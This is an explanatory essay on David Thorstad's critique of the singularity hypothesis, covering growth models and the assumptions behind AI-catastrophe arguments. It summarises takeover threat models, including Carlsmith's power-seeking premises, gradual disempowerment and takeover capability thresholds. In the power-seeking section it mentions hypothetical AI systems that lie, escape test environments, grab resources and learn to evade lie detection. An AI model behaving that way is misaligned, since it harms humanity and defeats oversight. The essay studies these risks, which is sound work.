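# David Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis and what AI-risk arguments assume

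## What is the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad rejects, and why does he reject it?

The singularity hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will come to improve AI systems, that each improved system will be better at making the next, and that this loop of recursive self-improvement will quickly leave machines far more intelligent than people. Humanity's fate would then depend largely on the machines. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have both defended the hypothesis at length, Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010) and Bostrom in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). The hypothesis is the first premise of the best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

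David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the case for the singularity hypothesis is weak. He first said so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version under the same title in 2024, and the text below follows that version unless it says otherwise.

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

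### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it produces a discontinuity in human history. Human destiny would then be in the hands of machines that are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. He takes the size of this gap from advocates of the hypothesis. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and Chalmers envisions a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

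Earlier sceptics mostly doubted the claims that "general intelligence" names something measurable in a machine or that machines would soon reach the human level. Thorstad accepts both claims for the sake of argument but disputes that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate, so his critique depends heavily on what "accelerating" means.

Growth can be measured in relative or absolute terms. Relative growth is percentage change, so going from 1 unit to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. Absolute growth is the amount added, so going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, because each year adds more units than the last while the percentage rate stays constant. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses. Its percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve goes to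 infinity at a finite date.

The singularity hypothesis that Thorstad rejects posits, in his summary, "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth". He calls hyperbolic growth the most common model of an intelligence explosion and spends some effort on how extreme it is, but his critique also covers exponential growth.

The wider target fits a little awkwardly with his remark that exponential growth is often too slow to make an explosion. At 2% a year, he calculates, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take about twenty. Both curves are exponential, but nobody would call the first an explosion, while the second would remake the world within one person's career. So the definition depends less on the type of curve than one might think, and mostly on how fast intelligence grows and by how much.

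The hypothesis also requires the growth to be sustained, and many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. Thorstad's example is the human population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population growth that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites instead shows the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

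### Bostrom's hyperbolic model

The model that Thorstad has most in view comes from a box in Bostrom's chapter. It starts from a schematic equation:

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

Here, I is the system's intelligence. Optimization power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. If recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, then its intelligence grows exponentially.

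To get a hyperbola, Bostrom also assumes that human engineers supply a constant effort c and that the system nonetheless doubles in capacity every 18 months. Constant effort then produces ever larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. The system then reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes as much to its own improvement as the humans do. Total effort is now c + I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I.

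The solution is easier to read with intelligence measured in units that make I equal to 1 at the crossover. The equation is then

dI/dt = cI(1 + I), with c = ln 2/18 per month.

Dividing both sides by I(1 + I) and integrating shows that the logarithm of I/(1 + I) rises by c every month, starting from the logarithm of one half. Rearranged, with t in months after the crossover, that is

I(t) = 1/(2^(1 − t/18) − 1).

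At t = 0 this gives 1, as it should. It reaches 2 after about 7.5 months, and at 18 months the denominator is zero and I is infinite. The percentage growth rate is c(1 + I), so it climbs along with intelligence itself, and that is what makes the curve hyperbolic. Set beside Thorstad's two exponential cases, the model looks like this:

| Gain in intelligence | 2% a year | Doubling every two years | Bostrom's model, after the crossover |
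|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 35 years | 2 years | 7.5 months |
| Tenfold | 116 years | 6.6 years | 15.5 months |
| Hundredfold | 233 years | 13.3 years | 17.7 months |
| Thousandfold | 349 years | 19.9 years | 17.97 months |

The step from a hundredfold to a thousandfold takes about a week. (Bostrom's text has 17.9 months for the thousandfold point, a small slip of rounding that Thorstad repeats.)

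Bostrom says that these scenarios are "for illustration only", that many other trajectories are possible, and that physical limits would stop the curve before infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He takes proponents to mean that a hyperbola might fit well over several orders of magnitude before something interrupts the growth. This somewhat weakens the population example, because almost everybody agrees that the curve would flatten, and the disagreement is about how high it would get first.

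Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. If a capability A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, it grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. A vertical asymptote requires the time for each improvement cycle to shrink towards zero, which he thinks is harder to achieve than recent models imply.

### How well the target fits Chalmers and Bostrom

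Chalmers is much less committed to speed than the word "explosion" implies. His argument has three stages: AI at least as intelligent as humans, then AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, then AI++, which is beyond us by roughly as much as we are beyond mice. The first should arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later stage should come "soon after" the one before, meaning within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but his argument doesn't depend on it, and his 2012 follow-up, *The Singularity: A Reply*, keeps the same time scales. All of this assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision prevents it.

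Chalmers also doesn't need the process to continue forever. He allows that a fixed multiple of human intelligence would be enough, and suggests a hundred. To increase a hundredfold in thirty years, intelligence would have to grow by about 17% a year. That is fast, and sustaining it for three decades would be remarkable, but it is exponential growth rather than hyperbolic. Thorstad's definition fits Chalmers's account well on how much intelligence grows, but only loosely on how fast.

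Thorstad's version of the hypothesis fits Bostrom's view more closely. Bostrom divides possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence into slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones, lasting months or years, and fast ones, lasting minutes, hours or days. His end point is more extreme than Thorstad's: an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. Thorstad reports that Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. Bostrom's own wording is slightly weaker, since he calls the slow scenario improbable but ends the chapter by saying that it "cannot be excluded". Even his moderate takeoff would not require hyperbolic growth, because doubling every six months gives a thousandfold gain in five years.

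### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions begins with the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary when its prior probability is low, and he holds that such a claim needs strong evidence before anyone should give it much credence. Showing that very fast growth is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, is not enough. Bostrom himself concedes that the base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is zero, since nothing like it has happened "outside myth and religion", and that the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions took decades at the very least. This principle only sets a standard of proof, and Thorstad's remaining reasons are his grounds for thinking that the evidence does not meet it.

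One of Thorstad's reasons for rejecting the singularity hypothesis is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each further catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. His best example is closer to AI. It is Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors, the progress that a fixed amount of research effort yields, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept the doublings going by adding more people and money.

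Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers would solve the problem only in part. Machines may be better than people at holding a large stock of knowledge, but they too would have only the harder ideas left to find. He adds that the effect may matter little for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. But over many cycles of self-improvement, even a mild decline in productivity compounds into a large one.

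However, chip capacity did keep doubling for those four decades, because research effort grew fast enough to make up for its falling productivity. In recursive self-improvement, the AI systems do the research, so research effort grows as they improve. Falling productivity therefore slows an explosion but doesn't necessarily prevent one. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than its productivity falls.

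Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks can slow growth. If one-tenth of a computation cannot be sped up, the whole computation can never run more than ten times faster. The same holds for a research programme that needs new hardware. Somebody has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He slightly overstates the result in his summary, where he says a single bottleneck is enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, because his argument shows only that it is enough to slow growth.

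Physical limits are the most concrete of the five. The best chips that Thorstad describes have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more tightly makes heat harder to remove and introduces quantum effects, and a new chip factory already costs billions of dollars. Thorstad argues that any route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles like these. Chalmers and Bostrom agree that physical limits exist but disagree with him about how far away they are. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains come anywhere near what physics allows, and Bostrom points out that electronic signals travel more than a million times faster than nerve impulses. The difficulty of shrinking transistors shows that one way of improving hardware is running out, but it is little evidence of how far above human level AI could go.

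Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The leading chip of 1972 had 3,500 transistors and that of 2022 had 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad expects most readers to balk at that. He also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, all fields where computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly at best. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would need it to grow faster still.

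This may be his most important reason, but it is also the one most open to an objection about units. That study measures chess and Go performance in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers noted in 2010 that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. Thorstad would reply that people who talk of a thousandfold gain in intelligence should explain what they are counting. That is a fair demand, but it also applies to the linear trends he cites.

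### The objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's argument rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. On his own figures, if every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

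Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of the computer pioneer Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single point on a long curve, and that it favors the thesis because it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also thinks the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

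These objections succeed, and Chalmers had partly invited them. In his reply to his commentators, he says that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he expresses mild disappointment that none of them had taken it up. His fallback is that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects.

Bostrom gives more detail, which Thorstad divides into three groups. Some of it is plausible but insufficient. An AI could improve by reading a whole library or by running on more hardware, but nothing shows that such gains would be large and lasting enough. Some of it restates the claim without evidence, such as the idea that a single software insight might produce superintelligence. The rest misreads history by using Moore's law in the hyperbolic model. Bostrom's argument requires capacity to have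 doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold, and a doubling of chip capacity is not a doubling of intelligence.

Bostrom admits in an endnote to the passage that investment and staff in the chip industry had grown, but he suggests that an 18-month doubling per unit of input becomes more plausible when one includes advances in software. Thorstad does not mention this endnote when he discusses the passage.

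The eighteen-fold rise also weakens the model less than it first appears to. It measures the effort needed for one more doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, and late doublings contain vastly more units than early ones. If chip capacity were intelligence, doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 would multiply intelligence about three millionfold. Even with the eighteen-fold rise in effort per doubling, the effort needed for each added unit would have fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. If recalcitrance falls at that rate in Bostrom's equation, growth beyond the crossover is roughly proportional to I to the power 1.8, instead of his I squared, and is still hyperbolic.

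Only the other half of the objection can defeat the model. If intelligence rose by just one equal step each time chip capacity doubled, each step took eighteen times as much effort at the end as at the beginning. In that case recalcitrance was rising, and Thorstad is right that growth would not even be exponential. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore largely about how intelligence relates to computing power and what scale to measure intelligence on, which remains unsettled.

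### From "implausible" to "undersupported"

Thorstad softened his language between the two versions of the paper. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the 2024 abstract. He recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis in 2022 and "low credence" in 2024. He also wrote in 2022 that the hypothesis's falsity should be uncontroversial, and in 2024 he kept that sentence but added that others may disagree.

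Calling an assumption implausible means that it is probably false, whereas an undersupported assumption may well be true. Thorstad has not really given up the stronger view, since the 2024 paper still says that the balance of evidence is against the singularity hypothesis and treats it as improbable. But not all of his arguments support that view. His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom can show only that two defences of the hypothesis fail. The case that it is improbable has to rest on its low starting probability and the four obstacles to growth, and how strongly those count against it depends on how much growth one has in mind.

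## How much growth do arguments for AI catastrophe assume?

In an argument about AI risk, "growth" can mean four things. Speed is how much AI improves in a given time, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. Duration is how long the improvement continues, and level is how capable AI has become by the end. The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad defines it, includes strong claims about all four, but most arguments for catastrophe require only some of them.

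The four need not occur together. Suppose intelligence grows as 1/(T − t), the simplest hyperbola, which reaches infinity in year T. Its growth rate is also 1/(T − t), so a century before T it grows by 1% a year, which is slow even though the growth is accelerating. A system that doubled every month for a year and then stopped would grow about four-thousandfold without its percentage growth rate ever rising. A system that starts close to human ability can surpass it with very little growth.

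Thorstad has not always distinguished speed from acceleration in the same way. In May 2024, *Summary* (Harris 2024) condensed Thorstad's paper for the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, commented that Thorstad seemed to conflate a fast takeoff with a slow but still hyperbolic one. In the exchange that followed, Thorstad distinguished accelerating growth, where the rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, where the rate has jumped to a higher level. He added that exponential growth is not accelerating, which is a stricter usage than his paper's. Under that usage, a steady climb to Chalmers's hundredfold gain over thirty years would not count as accelerating.

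These differences matter because a weaker claim can be true even if a stronger one is false. The singularity hypothesis implies that AI will surpass humans, so this weaker claim is at least as probable as the hypothesis and may be far more probable. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 5% chance can consistently give the weaker claim any probability from 5% to 100%.

Doubt about the singularity hypothesis can still lower confidence in the weaker claim that AI will surpass humans, because it makes one way of getting there less likely. Suppose a reader thinks that the hypothesis is 30% likely, and that AI has a 50% chance of surpassing humans even if the hypothesis is false. The total chance that AI surpasses humans is then 65%. If Thorstad persuades the reader to cut the 30% to 5%, the total falls to 52.5%. To lower it much further, he would have to show that the same obstacles stop AI before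 it surpasses humans.

### The Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument

The argument that depends most on growth is the one Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its first premise is the singularity hypothesis. The second is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine's goals need not include human welfare. The third is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and power. Such an AI might well seek what humanity needs to survive, and nobody would be able to stop it.

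In Thorstad's analysis, the first premise supports two claims. Speed supports the claim that a single project will get so far ahead that nobody can catch up, which would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the global level. The level of capability supports the claim that the winner will have "cognitive superpowers" great enough to impose its will on everyone else.

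Acceleration matters for the singleton too. Take two projects that follow the same curve, one of them six months behind the other. If both double in capability every two years, the leader always stays 1.2 times as capable as its rival. In Bostrom's hyperbolic model, which reaches tenfold at about 15.5 months, the leader is only 1.3 times as capable at the crossover, but almost 4 times at the tenfold point and 27 times at the hundredfold point. A modest head start turns into dominance only if the growth rate rises or is very high to begin with. (Even then, the rival must be unable to copy or steal the leader's work.)

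Duration has no separate job here. Growth has to go on only until one system dominates, whether that takes days or years.

### Power-seeking without an explosion

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out to state the worry without relying on explosive growth. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to foresee what gaining or keeping power would do for those plans. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it and all about the period up to 2070:

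1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that have large effects, say more than $1 trillion of damage.
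5. Some of this power-seeking will scale until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Premises 2, 3 and 6 are about incentives, engineering and value, and assume no growth beyond that in premise 1. Premise 4 adds only that people deploy the systems and that some of the systems misbehave on a large scale. Premise 1 assumes a level of capability, but Carlsmith says this level can fall short of superintelligence and even of "human-level AI" in the usual senses. Premise 1 also assumes a distant date. In 2021, he gave it about a 65% chance of coming true within 49 years, and he says the main arguments do not depend on any particular date.

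Premise 5 could reintroduce a larger growth assumption. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar in premise 1 low, and he admits that some systems that clear it might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. The argument still has to get from AI that beats the best hackers and strategists to AI that can disempower everyone, perhaps through more capable successors, more copies, or more access to money and weapons. Carlsmith names no threshold for serious risk and doubts that anyone has found one that is both necessary and sufficient. Thorstad directs his main criticism of the argument at this step to disempowerment.

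Carlsmith also distinguishes five kinds of "take-off" that people often lump together. AI capability could rise very rapidly, much faster than past trends would have predicted, or in a way that leaves one actor far ahead of the rest. AI-driven feedback loops could make capability grow explosively for a while, or one particular system could keep improving itself. A fast take-off could still follow past trends, keep many actors at similar levels, and involve no feedback loop. He thinks each kind could make an important difference to the risk, but his argument assumes none of them.

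Speed matters mainly because slower progress gives people longer to learn from what Carlsmith calls warning shots, early cases in which weaker systems lie, break out of a test environment or grab resources. Carlsmith is not very reassured by this. Punishing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect, and more capable systems are better at judging what people will detect. Warnings could therefore become rarer while the underlying problem remains. His estimate for the whole argument, which he calls rough and unstable, was about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later.

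In a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024, *Artificial Intelligence*) explicitly treat power-seeking and the singularity as separate but related arguments. A singularity is one reason to expect AI systems with radically greater abilities than any human, and such abilities are one way for power-seeking to succeed. They also describe two ways that don't need a single system orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of capable systems could seize power by cooperating. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as when a military lets AI control its drones.

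Bales and colleagues do not think either the defenders of the singularity or its critics have made a fully convincing case. They also raise a doubt about measurement that affects the four kinds of growth unequally. Saying that intelligence has doubled, or that its growth rate has risen, requires multiplying and dividing amounts of intelligence. If those amounts can only be ranked, claims about speed and acceleration have no definite meaning. But the claim that a system outperforms the best humans at hacking requires only a ranking. The doubt would therefore damage the singularity hypothesis but not Carlsmith's first premise.

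They also note that Chalmers's proportionality thesis has to hold only until AI is far beyond the human level. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis that assumes more modest growth.

### Gradual disempowerment

Another kind of scenario involves neither sudden improvement in AI nor AI that plots against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. They think the second reason is easy to overlook. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

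If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that don't. Most people lose their wages and, with them, their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow rich through automation can spend money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but lose their say over the economy's direction. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot meet their basic needs.

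The argument for gradual disempowerment includes no claim about acceleration and very little about speed, although Kulveit and colleagues expect regulation to lag behind. It does require a high level of capability, but more in the range of things AI can do than in how far it surpasses people at them. AI has to be a more competitive alternative to people in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship, whereas Carlsmith's first premise requires superiority at only some tasks. But an AI that was slightly better or cheaper than people at almost everything would be enough for gradual disempowerment, without being anywhere near a thousand times as intelligent.

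The argument also assumes that progress and adoption continue until people are dispensable. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this implausible. He objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow things down. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as they have with earlier technologies.

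This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that economic pressure would wear down political resistance. But that is a prediction about politics, and slower progress gives resistance more time to form, so an argument that assumes slower progress also has to assume that people will be more passive.

The assumptions compare as follows:

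| Argument | Speed | Acceleration | Duration | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom-Yudkowsky | From human level to superintelligence within a few years at most | Helps the leader pull away | Until one system dominates | Far beyond humanity |
| Power-seeking in six premises | Only a date, 2070, which is not essential | None | Until systems can disempower humanity | Above the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and enough in total for premise 5 |
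| Power-seeking through numbers or handover | None for each system, though copies may multiply quickly | None | Until AI systems hold enough power | About human level or above |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | None | Until people are dispensable | More competitive than people at almost everything |

### Does growth have to be "sustained"?

Thorstad defended the duration requirement in an exchange under Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of his working paper, also on the EA Forum. A commenter asked why growth had to be "prolonged" or "sustained", whether this meant five years or a hundred, and why a singularity would take more than a few days of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad replied that the requirement comes from the idea that a singularity is a discontinuity in history. Accelerating growth that soon ended would, he said, be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but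 "hardly a discontinuity". He thought the only way around this was to posit one or a few leaps straight towards superintelligence, which would be harder to defend and would give up the classic appeal to recursive self-improvement.

The commenter answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own fate. If intelligence passed the human level and then grew exponentially for another 200 years, the commenter argued, the break would surely have happened already. The commenter asked where on the curve Thorstad would place it. The thread contains no answer from him.

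The population example does not really support a requirement that growth last a minimum time. The growth continued for two centuries, which is hardly brief, and it falls short of a discontinuity because the gain was small, from about one billion people to about six. In Thorstad's paper, too, "sustained" concerns the level reached: high growth rates must continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. Intelligence that doubled ten times in a few days would meet this condition. The commenter was right to doubt that the idea of a singularity implies any minimum period.

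The commenter's criterion conflates losing first place in intelligence with losing control. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. An AI slightly smarter than any human, running in one company's data centre, would end humanity's time as the smartest species without controlling anything. So the point at which humans lose control is probably somewhere above human-level intelligence, but nothing in the exchange shows that it is several orders of magnitude above.

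### What level would be enough?

In the 2024 discussion, Harris objected that the case for rapid economic growth rests on AI automating human work, and that a further argument is needed to show that AI could also overpower us. Harris suspected that much of the disagreement was about whether people had in mind AI that could do many or most economically useful tasks, or AI that could manipulate and overpower all humans, however hard they resisted.

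Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has worked on existential risk, takes the singularity hypothesis to be roughly that "growth will accelerate a lot". His suggested test is whether the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, which means averaging more than about 26% a year. He considers this claim clearly stronger than Harris's first level and clearly weaker than the second, since humans might remain easily in control of such an economy.

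The proposal is useful because it shows that the world can be transformed without a catastrophe. But it measures the speed of economic growth, whereas Harris's two levels describe what AI can do, and the growth rate and the two levels need not be reached in any particular order. For example, AI might become able to overpower humanity before it has made the economy much larger.

Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, think something like this is more likely than not. They suggest asking directly when AI will be capable of a takeover, and in particular whether developers can reach that point without first using AI to expand the production of computing power more than tenfold beyond its existing trend. Such an expansion would require new chip factories, which take a long time to build. It would also make the power of AI obvious to everyone and give chip-equipment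 makers and their governments a say in what happened next.

Greenblatt and Mallen argue that takeover-capable AI could arrive without a huge expansion in computing power even if there is no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software at an ever faster rate on a fixed supply of computing power. Ordinary progress might happen to be fast at the critical stage, or a single large advance in algorithms might open up easy gains. Automating research might also speed up software progress just once, without an explosive feedback loop, and that could still make AI capable of takeover. They add that a software-only singularity, which many people focus on, might not be enough. If AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they think there is about a 75% chance that takeover-capable AI is feasible without the huge expansion in computing power, and a 60% chance that it actually arrives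 that way. They present these numbers as personal judgements that they may well revise.

The threshold for takeover capability is hard to define. Under one definition, an AI is takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding, perhaps with human allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. A commenter objected that present systems might already qualify, because any company or state with a guaranteed monopoly on powerful AI would have an enormous advantage. The test proposed in a later reply was whether plausible action on human institutions within a few months could still prevent a takeover. The commenter doubted that this would work either, since it would be very hard to stop a country like China from developing powerful AI in the long run. Under both definitions, the threshold depends on how well the rest of the world can defend itself, so it cannot be a fixed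 multiple of human intelligence.

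## Do Thorstad's doubts also apply to fast but limited growth?

Thorstad writes that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He also grants that early-stage research often keeps up a constant or increasing rate of growth. The first improvements to a new kind of AI, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, might come quickly because the easy ones would still be available. But he denies that such growth would continue over many orders of magnitude.

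Thorstad doesn't say how long a hop is. A tenfold gain takes a little over three doublings. A thousandfold gain, roughly the minimum that advocates of the singularity hypothesis have in mind, takes about ten. His five doubts are not equally strong against both gains.

### Tenfold and thousandfold gains

The computer chip industry gives a rough idea of how much harder research becomes over gains of different sizes. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. At that rate, the effort needed for one more doubling rises by a little over half over a tenfold gain, and almost fourfold over a thousandfold gain. A moderately growing AI workforce could make up for the smaller rise. Ideas may run out faster in AI software than they did in chips.

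The burden of proof is also lighter for a tenfold gain, but how much lighter depends on what is growing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that "effective compute" has grown about tenfold a year over the past decade. Effective compute is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes three years. There is no comparable record of tenfold gains in intelligence, partly because nobody agrees on how to measure them. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and they expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve eventually. But they add that nobody knows at what point frictions will begin to slow it.

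Bottlenecks can limit the size of a gain or its pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on size. Suppose an AI system depends on two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Overall efficiency A then follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If the process that AI can improve uses 90% of the compute at the start, the total gain can never exceed tenfold. Raising that limit to a thousandfold would require a starting share of 99.9%. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of the work more than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts".

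A bottleneck that limits only the pace of research is less of an obstacle. If people still have to do a tenth of the research, it can run at most ten times faster, but it can sustain that speed. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year, along with many of the dangers of an explosion, even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change.

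Physical limits hardly matter for a tenfold gain in software, because software can improve without new chips. They don't clearly rule out a thousandfold gain either. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But some kinds of software have less room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

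The doubt about sublinear growth is different because it applies to a tenfold gain as much as to a thousandfold one. If every tenfold increase in effective compute raises ability by the same amount, a thousandfold increase raises it only three times as much as a tenfold increase. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of ability, combines many AI benchmarks into a single score. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply a rise of about 15 points on this index for each tenfold increase. Whether 15 points would make AI dangerous depends on how close it already is to a dangerous level, which we can't infer from the growth rate.

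### The weak singularity hypothesis

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, their July 2025 reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson take the singularity hypothesis to posit a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They distinguish a strong version, which makes demanding assumptions about growth, from a weak version, which makes more modest ones. They think the arguments for the weak version are considerably more forceful and the objections to it less compelling, yet they find it "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, treating the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could change safety-relevant capabilities in a short time.

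The dangers Ord lists in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* help explain why the weak version might be almost as worrying. Self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months would mean a larger gap in capability between rivals, and a single misaligned system might corrupt all its successors. All of this could happen during a burst of progress that later slows.

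### A model of research that feeds itself

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also offer a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. It belongs to a family of models that economists use for innovation in general, and a simple member of that family is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here, A is the level of AI software, which can be thought of as the amount of work AI does on a fixed stock of chips, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises, which fits Thorstad's comparison with fishing.

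Once AI systems do the research, better software means more research labour. If L is proportional to A^γ, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λγ − β). It rises with A only if λγ is greater than β, that is, if r = λγ/β is greater than 1. Growth is exponential if r equals 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that β = 1 and λγ = 0.8, so that r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes 2^0.2 times as long as the last, which is about 15% longer. Growth slows down from the very beginning. But if the first doubling takes a month, three doublings take about 3.5 months and ten take about 20. Other values of r, again with β = 1 and a first doubling of one month, give these results:

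| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74% longer | 7.2 months | 28 years |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 5.2 months | 6.2 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.9 months | 20 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.3 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 months | 5.8 months |

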